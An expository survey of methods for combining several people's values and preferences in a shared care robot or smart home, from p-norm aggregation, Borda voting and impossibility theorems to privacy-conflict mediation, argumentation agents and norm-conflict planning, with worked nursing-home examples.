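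Suppose three residents weigh privacy against convenience. Ruth gives privacy a weight of 0, Omar 0.2 and Lena 1, and each person counts equally.

| *p* | Group's weight on privacy | Ruth's gap | Omar's gap | Lena's gap | Total of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

These are the median, the mean and the midpoint between the two extremes. The median would still be 0.2 if Lena's weight were only 0.3, so it doesn't depend on how far her weight is from the others. The midpoint doesn't depend on Omar's weight. With only two people, *p* = 1 doesn't select a single weight, because every weight between theirs has the same total distance from the two.

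Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling *p* = 1 utilitarian, since it maximises total satisfaction, and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, since it protects the worst-off. Both labels depend on the assumption that a gap of a given size bothers everyone equally. But a gap of 0.5 may slightly inconvenience Ruth and expose Lena's medical data. The utilitarian label also depends on dissatisfaction growing in proportion to the gap. If it grew with the square of the gap, the mean would give the highest total satisfaction. When there are several values, *p* = ∞ depends only on the largest gap on any single value, so it can neglect someone who is moderately unhappy about all of them.

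Averaging settles the earlier dispute about music, in which one resident weighted quiet, enjoyment and choice at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under these weights, the compromise, "music until 20:00", scores 0.4, compared with 0.2 for "music on request" and −0.2 for "no music", so the home adopts it. Averaging the two residents' scores for each norm gives the same numbers if they agree on how much each norm promotes each value.

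### Results from a Dutch town and 34 countries

People often don't agree on that, so Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregate in two steps. They combine people's interpretations, meaning which values each person considers relevant to which option, and then their value preferences. They tried this on 795 value systems from the Dutch energy consultation, which they took from estimates based on residents' choices and motivations. This table shows the average place each value took in the group's ranking, where 1 is the top:

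| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result is a five-way tie. Each value was ranked first by somebody and last by somebody else, so the midpoint is always third place. This will happen in most large, varied groups. The tie doesn't prioritize any value over another. It reduced the largest gap between the group and any individual from three places to two, but raised the average gap by 8%.

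The results for the interpretations were worse. With *p* = 1, the group's value-option matrix (1 for relevant, 0 for not) contained only zeros, because no value was relevant to any one policy for more than half the participants. Leadership came closest, at 45.2% for the policy in which the municipality takes the lead. With *p* = ∞, every entry was 0.5. Only the mean preserved differences between the six policies. The other two matrices made all six look identical, so the town could not use them to choose a policy.

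The second dataset, the European Values Study, shows the effect of weights between members. For each of 34 countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues set the weight on religiosity to the share of people who consider religion important, and gave the remaining weight to permissiveness.

| *p* | Weight on religiosity, all countries equal | Weight on religiosity, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
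| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinite | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Weighting by population turns a narrow preference for religiosity into one for permissiveness, but only for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2. When *p* is infinite, the population weights drop out of the formula. The result, 0.58, is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), and the other 32 countries don't affect it.

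A designer can't reuse one group's value of *p* for another, either. In the Dutch data, the result was about equally close to the utilitarian and egalitarian results when *p* was near 3, and it became practically egalitarian at 13 to 15. In the European data, it became practically egalitarian at 6 or 7. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot the distances to the utilitarian and egalitarian results before choosing *p*.

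*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) suggests *p* = 1 for groups that broadly agree and *p* = ∞ for decisions that matter mainly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. It recommends intermediate values for correcting low turnout among poorer citizens and lists them as carrying no risk of bias, which seems too generous. In the privacy example, *p* = 2 moves the result away from the majority, Ruth and Omar, and still leaves Lena with the largest gap.

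### How much each person counts

A household might want Lena to count for more when the data are hers. Suppose she counts three times as much as each of the others. The weighted mean rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The weighted median rises from 0.2 to 1, her own preference, because she now outweighs Ruth and Omar together. The midpoint stays at 0.5 however much she counts. The effect of tripling her weight therefore depends on the household's choice of *p*.

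Somebody also has to decide whose preferences go into the formula. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still be misaligned because it serves some principals at the expense of others. He counts the people a system affects among its possible principals, along with its owners and users. On this view, the night nurse and Lena's visitors may have a claim to be included. Equal weights for the three residents would leave them out, so weighting users equally isn't neutral. LaCroix treats this as a matter of governance, which means that the people affected need some way to contest the weights, and the formula can't provide one.

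### When one compromise represents nobody

None of the three residents gives privacy a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. Whether this matters depends on the available options. A compromise works for room temperature, where most people can tolerate a difference of a degree or two. It works badly for music if half volume is too quiet for Ruth to follow but still loud enough to keep Omar from reading.

Abia Alonso and colleagues see a deeper problem when people interpret a value in opposite ways. For example, some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun. If a system averages their judgements, it produces a notion of security that neither side holds. They suggest first grouping people with similar interpretations, or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security" so that people can rank the two. These methods could also help in the common room, where one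 resident may need quiet at night and another in the afternoon.

They also propose another measure of distance, minimal decision divergence, which would count two value systems as close if they lead to similar decisions. Residents with different weights who would choose the same norms would then have nothing to compromise about. This looks better suited to a robot than comparing weights, since residents live with the robot's norms and never see the weights, but the paper leaves the method to future work.

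Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, reply to the objection by computing several agreements, one for each group of similar people. Each person starts with their own value system and a tolerance, which is how far they are willing to move. A software agent acting for person *i* repeatedly updates their weights *Ωᵢ*:

*Ωᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *P*[*Ωᵢ*(*t*) + *ε* Σⱼ (*Ωⱼ*(*t*) − *Ωᵢ*(*t*)) + *α*(*t*) ∇*uᵢ*(*Ωᵢ*(*t*))]

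The sum runs over the people linked to *i* and moves *i* a little towards them. The last term pulls *i* back towards the original weights, and *P* adjusts the result so that the weights still add up to 1. A similar formula updates people's interpretations. Two people stay linked only while their differences are within both their tolerances. The pull *α* weakens over time, so everyone in a linked group ends up with the same value system.

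The pull depends on a utility function that falls faster for values a person cares about:

*uᵢ*(*Ω*) = −Σⱼ [(*ωⱼ* − *ωᵢⱼ*) / (1 − *ωᵢⱼ*)]²

Here *ωⱼ* is the agreed weight on value *j*, and *ωᵢⱼ* is the weight that person *i* originally gave it. Moving by 0.1 on a value with an original weight of 0.6 costs 0.0625, four times as much as the same move on a value with a weight of 0.2. In the privacy example, a tolerance of about 0.3 would let Ruth and Omar agree on something between 0 and 0.2, while Lena kept her own view. (The method needs weights strictly between 0 and 1, so Ruth and Lena would have to be slightly less extreme.)

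Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on both datasets that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, this time with 876 Dutch participants. They set the tolerance at four levels, from the lowest quartile of the distances between participants up to the maximum, and got 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups. The strictest level produced one large group and many people on their own. They favour the version with eight groups, which disagree sharply. Becoming a major national energy supplier is the best policy for one group and the worst for another.

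The countries formed 11, 2 or 1 groups. When there were two, the religious group was mostly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and the permissive group was mostly Western European ones. The paper says that the religious group approves more of both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The labels are probably swapped, because the more permissive countries approve more in the underlying country figures.

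People's utilities improved substantially compared with a single agreement from the earlier method, but utility here means closeness to one's own value system, so smaller groups score better almost by definition. Putting each of the 876 participants in their own group would give the highest score. The comparison also used *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞ but not the mean, which would do better on a measure based on squared gaps. The researchers chose the tolerances and didn't ask participants whether they accepted their group's agreement.

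A town can use several agreements if like-minded people live in the same areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest. A single shared device can do so only when it can apply one group's agreement without imposing it on the others. The robot can follow Lena's privacy rules for Lena's data and Ruth's for Ruth's. When everyone in the room belongs to one group, it can use that group's agreement. When both groups are there, it could give each a share of the evenings in proportion to its size. This works for music, because a silent evening on Tuesday can make up for waltzes on Monday. It doesn't work for a recording with both Ruth's and Lena's voices on it, because if the robot shares the recording on Ruth's evening, it can't undo that on Lena's.

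### Voting by learned models

A robot will face situations that no resident has judged, and it can't call a vote each time. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed predicting each person's vote with a statistical model. They used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They fitted a set of weights to each person's answers, averaged the weights into one model of society, and used that model to choose in new dilemmas.

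Much of the criticism concerns what such a vote would prove. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the researchers behind the website said that its original purpose was purely descriptive, so the voting system turned a record of opinions into a guide to action. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of a model of these preferences is already an ethical choice, which does not come from the data. Both objections carry less weight for music in a common room, because residents' preferences give them some right to decide what they listen to, but no right to decide by vote whose life a car should spare.

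Averaging weights also disadvantages minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analysed a population with two internally united groups and found that the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 30% of residents care only about noise, 70% care only about waiting time, and cases vary evenly on both. Under the averaged model, the minority wins about 26% of disputes. The paper found that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If the two sets of weights were nearly opposite, at an angle of 150 degrees instead of 90, the minority would win only about one dispute in eight.

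*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) kept the models separate. It worked with a service that collects donated food and decides which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's staff each built models of how they would decide. The models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that the process made the procedure and the distribution of food fairer.

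The Borda count uses the residents' rankings of the music norms, without asking them for numbers. One resident ranks music until 20:00 first, then no music, then music on request. The other ranks music on request first, then music until 20:00, then no music. A norm gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. The compromise, music until 20:00, wins again with 2 + 1 = 3 points, while music on request gets 2 and no music gets 1.

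These projects have ended, but later papers develop the idea. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) cites both and develops a ranking rule for making proportional decisions over a sequence. Proportionality here means that a group making up a third of the residents would get its way in roughly a third of disputes. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute, and suggests that these models could vote by the Borda count. It does not build such a system, and describes its own test systems as centrally controlled. It also suggests weighting votes by how much each contribution improves the result. That may suit a research consortium, but in a nursing home it would give the least say to the residents who have told the robot the least.

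A learned model can also misrepresent the person it votes on behalf of. In the kidney studies, models of the same person trained on different sessions sometimes gave different answers. A model also always produces a vote, even when the person would have said "it depends". Residents should be able to see and overrule their model's vote.

### Averages, misery and priority in smart homes

Smart-home researchers mostly use simpler rules. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes* (Chaki and Bouguettaya, 2021) compares three of them on a dispute over the television. Each resident's score for a channel reflects how often they have watched it at that hour. *Average* picks the channel with the highest mean score, *least misery* the one whose lowest score is highest, and *most pleasure* the one with the highest single score. The table leaves out channel 4, which was not among anyone's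 top three.

| Channel | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.44 | 20.00 | 16.08 | 18.51 | 16.08 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 14.48 | 17.20 | 14.12 | 15.27 | 14.12 | 17.20 |
| 3 | 15.20 | 14.52 | 14.40 | 14.71 | 14.40 | 15.20 |
| 5 | 11.04 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 17.01 | 11.04 | 20.00 |

Channel 1 wins under *average* and *least misery* and ties for first under *most pleasure*. Chaki and Bouguettaya object that nobody asked for it this evening, since the residents requested channels 3, 2 and 5. Their own method combines past viewing with current requests to calculate an "ideal" score for each resident, then picks the channel whose scores are closest to the ideal, which here is channel 2.

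That result is odd, because every resident has watched channel 1 more than channel 2. Channel 1 loses because its scores are too far above the ideal, which the method treats as a fault. A simpler remedy would be to consider only the channels that somebody requested. The choice of rule would then matter, because *average* and *most pleasure* would pick channel 5, while *least misery* would pick channel 3. *Average* would let two keen viewers outvote the resident who hardly ever watches channel 5, while *least misery* would give all three something they watch moderately often.

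Scores based on viewing habits cause another problem, because a resident who rarely watches television has low scores for everything. She barely affects the average, but under *least misery* the lowest score is always hers, so she decides every choice. Converting each person's scores to a common scale would help.

Chaki and Bouguettaya's method beat all three rules on a measure of satisfaction, but the experiments used artificial homes. For one dataset, the researchers merged sensor records from four people and assigned them channels at random. For the other, they treated film ratings from 290 households as preferences for channels. They calculated satisfaction from the same kind of scores, without asking any residents.

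Other systems give control to whoever switches the device on first, or rank the users permanently. Hoffner and Kaufman (2024), in *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources*, arrange everyone who can write rules into a tree, with an administrator at the top. A person's rules override those of anyone below them on the same branch. If two people of equal rank disagree, the system refers the conflict to the nearest person above both.

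The tree suits cases in which someone has a good reason to overrule the others, such as a landlord whose rule keeps the house above 5°C in winter so that the pipes don't freeze. Separate permissions can limit that power. In one of the paper's examples, the owner may set the temperature but not control the lights. The tree doesn't resolve disputes between people on the same level, so if all the residents of a nursing home are on one level, every dispute about music goes to the manager.

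Hoffner and Kaufman also let each user add others below themselves. This ranks people automatically and keeps whoever set up the system above a partner or lodger who joined later. It would formalize an inequality that is already common. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Geeng and Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that the person who installs the devices has an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. The evidence is old, and because most participants were installers, it offers little insight into how the others saw things. But product design has also favoured installers, as with the Google speaker controls that only the installer could manage until 2024.

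### What no ranking rule can do

It would be convenient if one rule were simply the best. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
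- No single person's ranking always decides.

The Borda count fails the third condition. Suppose three residents rank silence in the evening first, music on request second and music all evening last. Two others rank music on request first, music all evening second and silence last. Silence gets 6 points, music on request 7 and music all evening 2, so music on request wins. If the home drops music all evening, which was nobody's first choice, silence wins by 3 to 2. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the outcome even when the residents' preferences stay the same. The mean ranking of the Dutch values has the same weakness, because ordering values by average place amounts to a Borda count when there are no ties.

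The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to a robot that averages numerical weights. But averaging assumes that Omar's 0.2 means the same as Lena's 0.2, and nothing in their answers can confirm that.

### Reporting false preferences

Any rule also lets people influence the result by lying. In the privacy example, the mean is 0.4 and Omar wants 0.2. If he reports 0, the mean falls to 0.33, which is closer to what he wants. Lena can't offset this because she has already reported the maximum.

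Under the median, nobody gains by lying. Omar gets his own weight of 0.2 by telling the truth. Ruth can change the result only by reporting more than 0.2, and Lena only by reporting less, which would move it further from the weights they want, 0 for Ruth and 1 for Lena. Under the midpoint, Lena could gain by lying if her true weight were 0.8, because claiming 1 would raise the result from 0.4 to 0.5.

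Votes over separate options are harder to protect against lying. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options and people may rank them in any order, either one person decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by lying. In the vote on evening music, for example, if two of the three residents who want silence falsely rank music on request last, that option drops to 5 points, music all evening gets 4, and silence wins with 6.

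The median avoids this result because it is meant for a narrower range of preferences, in which each person has one favourite point on a scale and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, for such preferences, a household can include fixed numbers alongside the residents' reports, take the median, and still give nobody a reason to lie. With three residents and two fixed numbers, both set to 1, the median is always the highest weight any resident reports. The robot would then protect privacy as much as Lena wants, which makes sense for personal data. With one fixed number at each end of the scale instead, the result is the ordinary median of the residents' reports.

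These guarantees fail if Ruth likes music loud or off but hates it faint, because she then has two favourite points. Taking the median separately for each of several values also causes a problem. If three residents each put 0.6 on a different value and 0.2 on each of the other two, the median for every value is 0.2, so the weights add up to only 0.6. Rescaling them to 1 can give people a reason to lie again.

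With learned models, any lying happens earlier, when people answer the training questions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* also examined what happens when both groups report strategically and the system averages their weights. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, because one group always has a reason to change its answers. When a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute.

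People can also mislead a robot that learns by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that first observes several people's choices and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People may choose misleadingly to influence what the robot does later, but they have to live with those choices in the meantime, and the researchers explored how far this discourages deception. To convince the robot that he can't bear music, Omar has to leave the room every time it plays, giving up his chair and the conversation. He gives up nothing by ticking "strongly object" on a form, so there is more reason to use a median when a robot relies on forms.

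## Settling single cases by concession and argument

A Borda count treats a dispute about background music the same way as one about a medical record. Other methods settle one dispute at a time and let the outcome depend on how much the case matters to each person. Researchers have mostly developed these methods for multi-party privacy conflicts, in which the people involved in a photo or document want different audiences for it.

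Suppose the care robot takes a group photo on an outing. Ruth wants every resident's family to see it, but Lena has quarrelled with her son and doesn't want him to. If the home followed the usual practice on social media, whoever uploaded the photo would decide who sees it, and the others could only complain afterwards.

### Estimating who would give way

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, proposed a mediator, a program that looks for conflicts over a shared item and suggests how to settle them. Each person's privacy policy lists the groups of friends who may see the item, plus any individual exceptions. Because people group their friends differently, the mediator compares the policies viewer by viewer, recording whether each policy would allow (1) or deny (0) that person access. A viewer is in conflict if one policy allows them access and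 another denies it.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob appear in the same photo. Alice wants to share it with her friends except Eve, and Frank is not on her list of friends. Bob wants to share it with Charlie, Dan, Eve and Frank. The mediator finds that Alice's and Bob's preferences conflict over Eve and Frank, and holds the photo back until the two users settle the matter.

It then estimates how willing each of them is to give way. It starts from the strength of their ties to other people, from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friend). Existing tools can estimate these from people's activity online, or users can enter them. From the ties and the policies, it calculates two numbers:

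- The sensitivity of the item, *S*. For each of a person's groups, the mediator finds the weakest tie among the members who may see the item, or uses 5 if none of them may. *S* is the average over the groups.
- The importance of the viewer, *I*. This is the gap between the person's tie to the viewer and the weakest tie allowed in the viewer's group. If the viewer is in no group, the mediator uses *S* instead of the weakest tie.

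The person's willingness to change her mind about that viewer is

*W* = ½ × [(5 − *I*) / (5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*) / (5 + *S*)]

The weakest tie Alice allows is 2, so *S* = 2. Her tie to Eve is 1, so *I* = 1 and *W* = ½ × (4/6 + 3/7) = 0.55, which counts as high because it is above 0.5.

| Viewer | Alice's wish | Her willingness to change it | Bob's wish | His willingness to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
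| Eve | Keep out | 0.55 (high) | Let in | 0.38 (low) | Eve sees the photo |
| Frank | Keep out | 0.43 (low) | Let in | 0.67 (high) | Frank doesn't see it |

(The paper prints 0.34 and 0.71 for Bob, which match the formula only if his two groups of friends count as one. The results are the same either way.)

The results come from three concession rules. Under the "I do not mind" rule, people with high willingness give way. Under the "I understand" rule, someone with low willingness who wants to share also gives way if another person with low willingness objects. Under the third rule, people stick to their choice in all other cases. If everyone's willingness is high, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie.

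Worryingly, the mediator gives access to Eve, the one person Alice excluded by name. It treats the exclusion as minor because Eve's tie is only just below the weakest one Alice allowed, but Alice may have had a good reason for it, such as Eve being her manager. The same formula would let Lena keep the photo from her son without telling anyone about the quarrel. If her family is her only group and the weakest tie she allows is 2, her tie of 5 to him makes *I* = 3 and *W* = 0.34.

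The formula also rewards exaggeration. Someone who lets nobody see the photo has a sensitivity of 5, which makes the second fraction 0 and caps her willingness at 0.5. That counts as low, so her objection always wins. Anyone who discovers this can veto every photo by choosing the strictest setting. Such a veto is easier to defend for photos than for music in a common room, because people can't unsee a photo.

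To test the mediator, Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photos each and choose a policy for each photo. The researchers then told them that others in the picture wanted something different for one viewer, and asked whether they would give way. Of the 500 cases, the "I do not mind" rule applied to 172, "I understand" to 111 and no concession to 217. The mediator's predictions matched people's answers clearly more often than three fixed rules did. Of those three, letting any objector veto came closest, followed by majority voting and then letting the uploader decide.

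This supports the idea that concessions depend on the case. But participants gave up nothing by conceding over an imaginary photo, so they may have overstated how willing they are to concede. They also answered individually, so the study couldn't measure how often everyone in a real photo would accept the proposed result. If even one person rejects it, the group has to negotiate among themselves. The photo stays private in the meantime, which favors anyone who objects to sharing it and won't concede.

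### Bargaining over the whole audience

The mediator deals with each viewer separately, so Alice can't accept Eve in return for Bob giving up Frank. Negotiation allows such trades. In *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (Such and Rovatsos, 2014), two software agents bargain over a complete list of who may see the item. Each user's policy has a threshold for how close a viewer must be, and any exceptions. A deal is worth less to an agent the further it moves the threshold from its user's choice and the more exceptions it needs.

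In one example, closeness runs from 0 to 10, and two people disagree about two viewers:

| | Threshold | Closeness to viewer 3 | Closeness to viewer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Second person | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The first person would exclude both viewers and the second would include both. They could share with viewer 3 but not viewer 4 if the first lowered her threshold by one point, to 4, and the second raised his by one point, to 5. Neither would need to make an exception. To include both viewers, the first person would have to lower her threshold by four points. To exclude both, the second would have to raise his threshold and also make an exception.

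Such and Rovatsos use a one-step protocol in which both agents make a single proposal at the same time. This spares users a long exchange of offers, but the agents must first consider every possible deal. Each extra viewer whose access is disputed doubles the number of deals, so 20 viewers produce over a million. The researchers therefore tested shortcuts that examine only promising deals, and found one that was fast enough for social media and came close to the best result.

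These experiments measured computing performance, so they don't show whether people would like the deals. Such and Criado later objected that game-theoretic approaches to negotiation assume people are perfectly rational and leave out social considerations. Someone may drop a request just because a friend looks embarrassed in the picture, but an agent that considers only how far a deal is from its user's policy would require something in return.

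### Agents that argue

Neither method uses Lena's reasons for objecting. An agent that argues for her can use them, but it may have to reveal them. In *PACCART*, Di Scala and Yolum (2023) designed an agent to limit this disclosure.

In a PACCART dispute, two agents take turns adding arguments built from the facts and rules their users have given them. Each argument must attack the other side's case or defend the agent's own. The first agent with nothing more to add loses, and the agent that opened the dispute has the burden of proof.

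To protect its user's reasons, the agent can use the shortest argument that will do. It can also sort its material into levels, from the least to the most private, and move to the next level only with a set probability. Lena's agent might have three levels:

1. She looks tired in the photo.
2. She doesn't want people to know where she was that day.
3. She has quarrelled with her son.

If the agent has a 25% chance of moving on each time it runs out of arguments, it will reveal the quarrel in about 6% (0.25²) of the disputes that get that far. With a 75% chance, it will do so in about 56%.

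Di Scala and Yolum match these settings to five types of user, based on how much people know about privacy and how hard they try to protect it. Knowledgeable users get more levels, and motivated users get agents that are less willing to move down them. The types range from "fundamentalists", who know and care a lot about privacy, to the "marginally concerned".

In simulated disputes, agents more willing to reveal information won more often, while those with finer levels kept more information private but lost more often. Shorter arguments improved both win rate and privacy. An agent without these settings won 18.5% of its disputes and kept 66% of its information private. The five personalised agents averaged between 60% and 70% across the two measures.

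The fundamentalists' agents revealed the least and won the least, while those of the marginally concerned won the most. Di Scala and Yolum conclude that no type of user is at a disadvantage, but the average hides this difference. If Lena is a fundamentalist, her agent may keep the quarrel secret but lose the dispute, and its high score for concealment would matter little to her if her son saw the photo.

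The contest also doesn't measure how much harm a decision would do. A resident who has supplied many facts and rules gives her agent more arguments to use, and an agent that will use private material has an advantage over one that won't. PACCART can list weak arguments for its user to strengthen, which helps people who have the time and skill to do it. Agents on the same side can also work as a team, so Lena's agent could use arguments from Omar's if he objected too, but this wouldn't help her if nobody shared her view.

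In a survey, 105 people rated how much they would trust such an agent, from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). The basic version scored 2.86 on average. With concealment, personalisation, teamwork and explanations added, the average rose to 3.47. When participants then rated the basic version again, its average fell to 2.36, so the comparison seems to have affected their ratings. Participants had only read descriptions of the agent. Among fundamentalists, no version averaged more than 2.13, although only eight took part. In interviews with eight people, two said their trust would depend heavily on who made the agent.

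### Recommending a compromise and explaining it

*ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) uses argument to find a compromise, not to defeat an opponent. Each person in a photo has an agent, which scores the possible audiences and sends the scores to the uploader's agent. Each score combines the person's utility and values.

A user's utility depends on who can see the photo and how close they are to her. It rises when the people she chose are included and falls when they are left out. She also says whether she would rather share too widely or too narrowly, which determines whether extra viewers raise or lower her utility.

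ELVIRA measures a user's values with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, which ranks four tendencies: finding a compromise, preserving security, making others happy and getting one's own way. The tendencies get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from first to last. The agent adds the weights of the tendencies an audience promotes and subtracts the weights of those it demotes. It then multiplies the total by the user's utility, keeping the result negative if both numbers are negative.

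Suppose Alice ranks making others happy first, then security, compromise and getting her own way. The audience she chooses gets Alice her own way, but it makes nobody else happy and isn't a compromise, so its value total is 1 − 4 − 2 = −5. Multiplied by a utility of 8, this gives a score of −40. Bob's stricter choice makes him happy and adds security, but it isn't a compromise or what Alice asked for, so its total is 4 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 4. Its utility is only 5, but it scores 20, so Alice's agent favours Bob's audience.

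The uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores for each audience. It recommends one that nobody would reject, where no other audience has a higher total and none with at least the same total would promote people's values better.

One weakness is that a person's utility grows with the number of viewers they are close to, so someone who knows half the audience well will tend to influence the total more than someone who knows two viewers well. Putting the utilities on a common scale would help, as with the television scores.

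ELVIRA's message to each user describes the conflict, including what the others wanted, and gives reasons for the recommendation. If the recommendation differs from the user's own choice, the message compares the two. This could defeat Lena's purpose, because telling Ruth that Lena wanted to leave out her son would reveal much of what Lena was trying to hide. Di Scala and Yolum make a related criticism that ELVIRA's agents can't conceal anything because they are assumed to share the same knowledge. A safer message would tell each person how the result affects them and say only that someone else objected, though this would hide nothing in a dispute between two people.

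According to Mosca and Such, a user study found ELVIRA's solutions more acceptable and its explanations more satisfactory than those of existing approaches. The detailed results are more mixed. In one experiment, 64 people each considered three conflicts and rated three versions of the message: one without reasons, one listing the benefits of the recommendation, and one comparing the recommendation with their own choice. Both versions with reasons scored higher than the one without, and they did not differ significantly from each other overall. But people saw the versions side by side and rated them on qualities such as level of detail, on which a message without reasons could hardly score well.

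In another experiment, 335 people each saw recommendations from one of four systems. Those who saw ELVIRA's recommendations found them more acceptable than other participants found recommendations based only on utility or on the uploader's choice. The effects were small (0.18 to 0.30). Overall, ELVIRA did not differ significantly from a system that considered only values and lacked ELVIRA's tailored explanations.

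These studies show that people like to get reasons, but not that reasons make them accept an outcome. ELVIRA differed from the alternatives in both the audiences it recommended and the messages it gave, so either could explain the difference in results. A clearer test would give two groups the same recommendation, include reasons for only one group, and compare how many people in each accept it.

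### When accepted norms still clash

Even norms that every resident has accepted can conflict when the robot has to act. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let a robot suspend norms temporarily, with a penalty for doing so. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". A program turns each norm into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the robot's behaviour still satisfies the norm.

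The program then combines the automata with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. At every step *t*, the robot chooses an action and decides which norms to keep. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, so that the step doesn't count as a violation, but adds the norm's weight *w* to the cost:

cost = Σₜ *γ*ᵗ × (sum of the weights *w* of the norms suspended at step *t*)

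The discount factor *γ* makes later suspensions count slightly less. A planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost, so the robot tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum robot with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot's norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. When the robot finds a puddle that it would be damaged by vacuuming up, it waits three steps for the water to dry. Waiting has a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the puddle.

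Next, the robot finds broken glass while a person is on the phone. It interrupts the call to warn them, then leaves the glass there forever, at an expected cost of about 104. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot and cost 200. Of the 104 points, 100 are for never cleaning the room, and that figure comes from the discount factor, since 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With a factor of 0.995, it would be 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. The discount factor, which few residents would understand, can therefore determine which norm the robot violates. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

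Now imagine that the nursing home has adopted four norms:

| Norm | Weight | Clashes with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay silent while someone is on the phone | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| 2. Announce aloud when someone's tablets are due | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Play music on request | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| 4. Play no music after 20:00 | 3 | 3 |

Omar's tablets are due while Ruth is on the phone. If the robot announces them immediately, it suspends norm 1 for a minute, for a penalty of 5. If it waits, it suspends norm 2, for a penalty of 2 per minute. If we ignore the discount, the robot should wait if Ruth will finish in two minutes (a penalty of 4), but speak if she needs three (a penalty of 6). If it doesn't know how long she needs, it can use the chance *p* that the call ends in any given minute. The expected wait is 1/*p* minutes and the expected penalty is 2/*p*, so the robot should interrupt if *p* is below 40%.

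Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, settles clashes between norms in advance. He draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that clash, then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Norms of the same colour are therefore compatible. In the nursing home, norms 1 and 4 get one colour, and norms 2 and 3 get the other.

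The method scores each colour, for example by counting how often its norms outrank the ones they clash with. A norm can outrank another because it comes from a higher authority, is newer or is more specific. Ranking the home's norms by weight instead puts norm 1 above norms 2 and 3, and norm 4 above norm 3. The first colour then scores 3 and the second 0, so the robot keeps norms 1 and 4.

Joyce's simplest version drops the losing norms altogether. The residents would lose their music and Omar would never hear another reminder, although these norms cause trouble only some of the time. A more advanced version restricts the losing norms instead, a step he calls curtailment. Norm 2 becomes "announce aloud when someone's tablets are due, unless someone is on the phone", and norm 3 gets exceptions for phone calls and the hours after 20:00.

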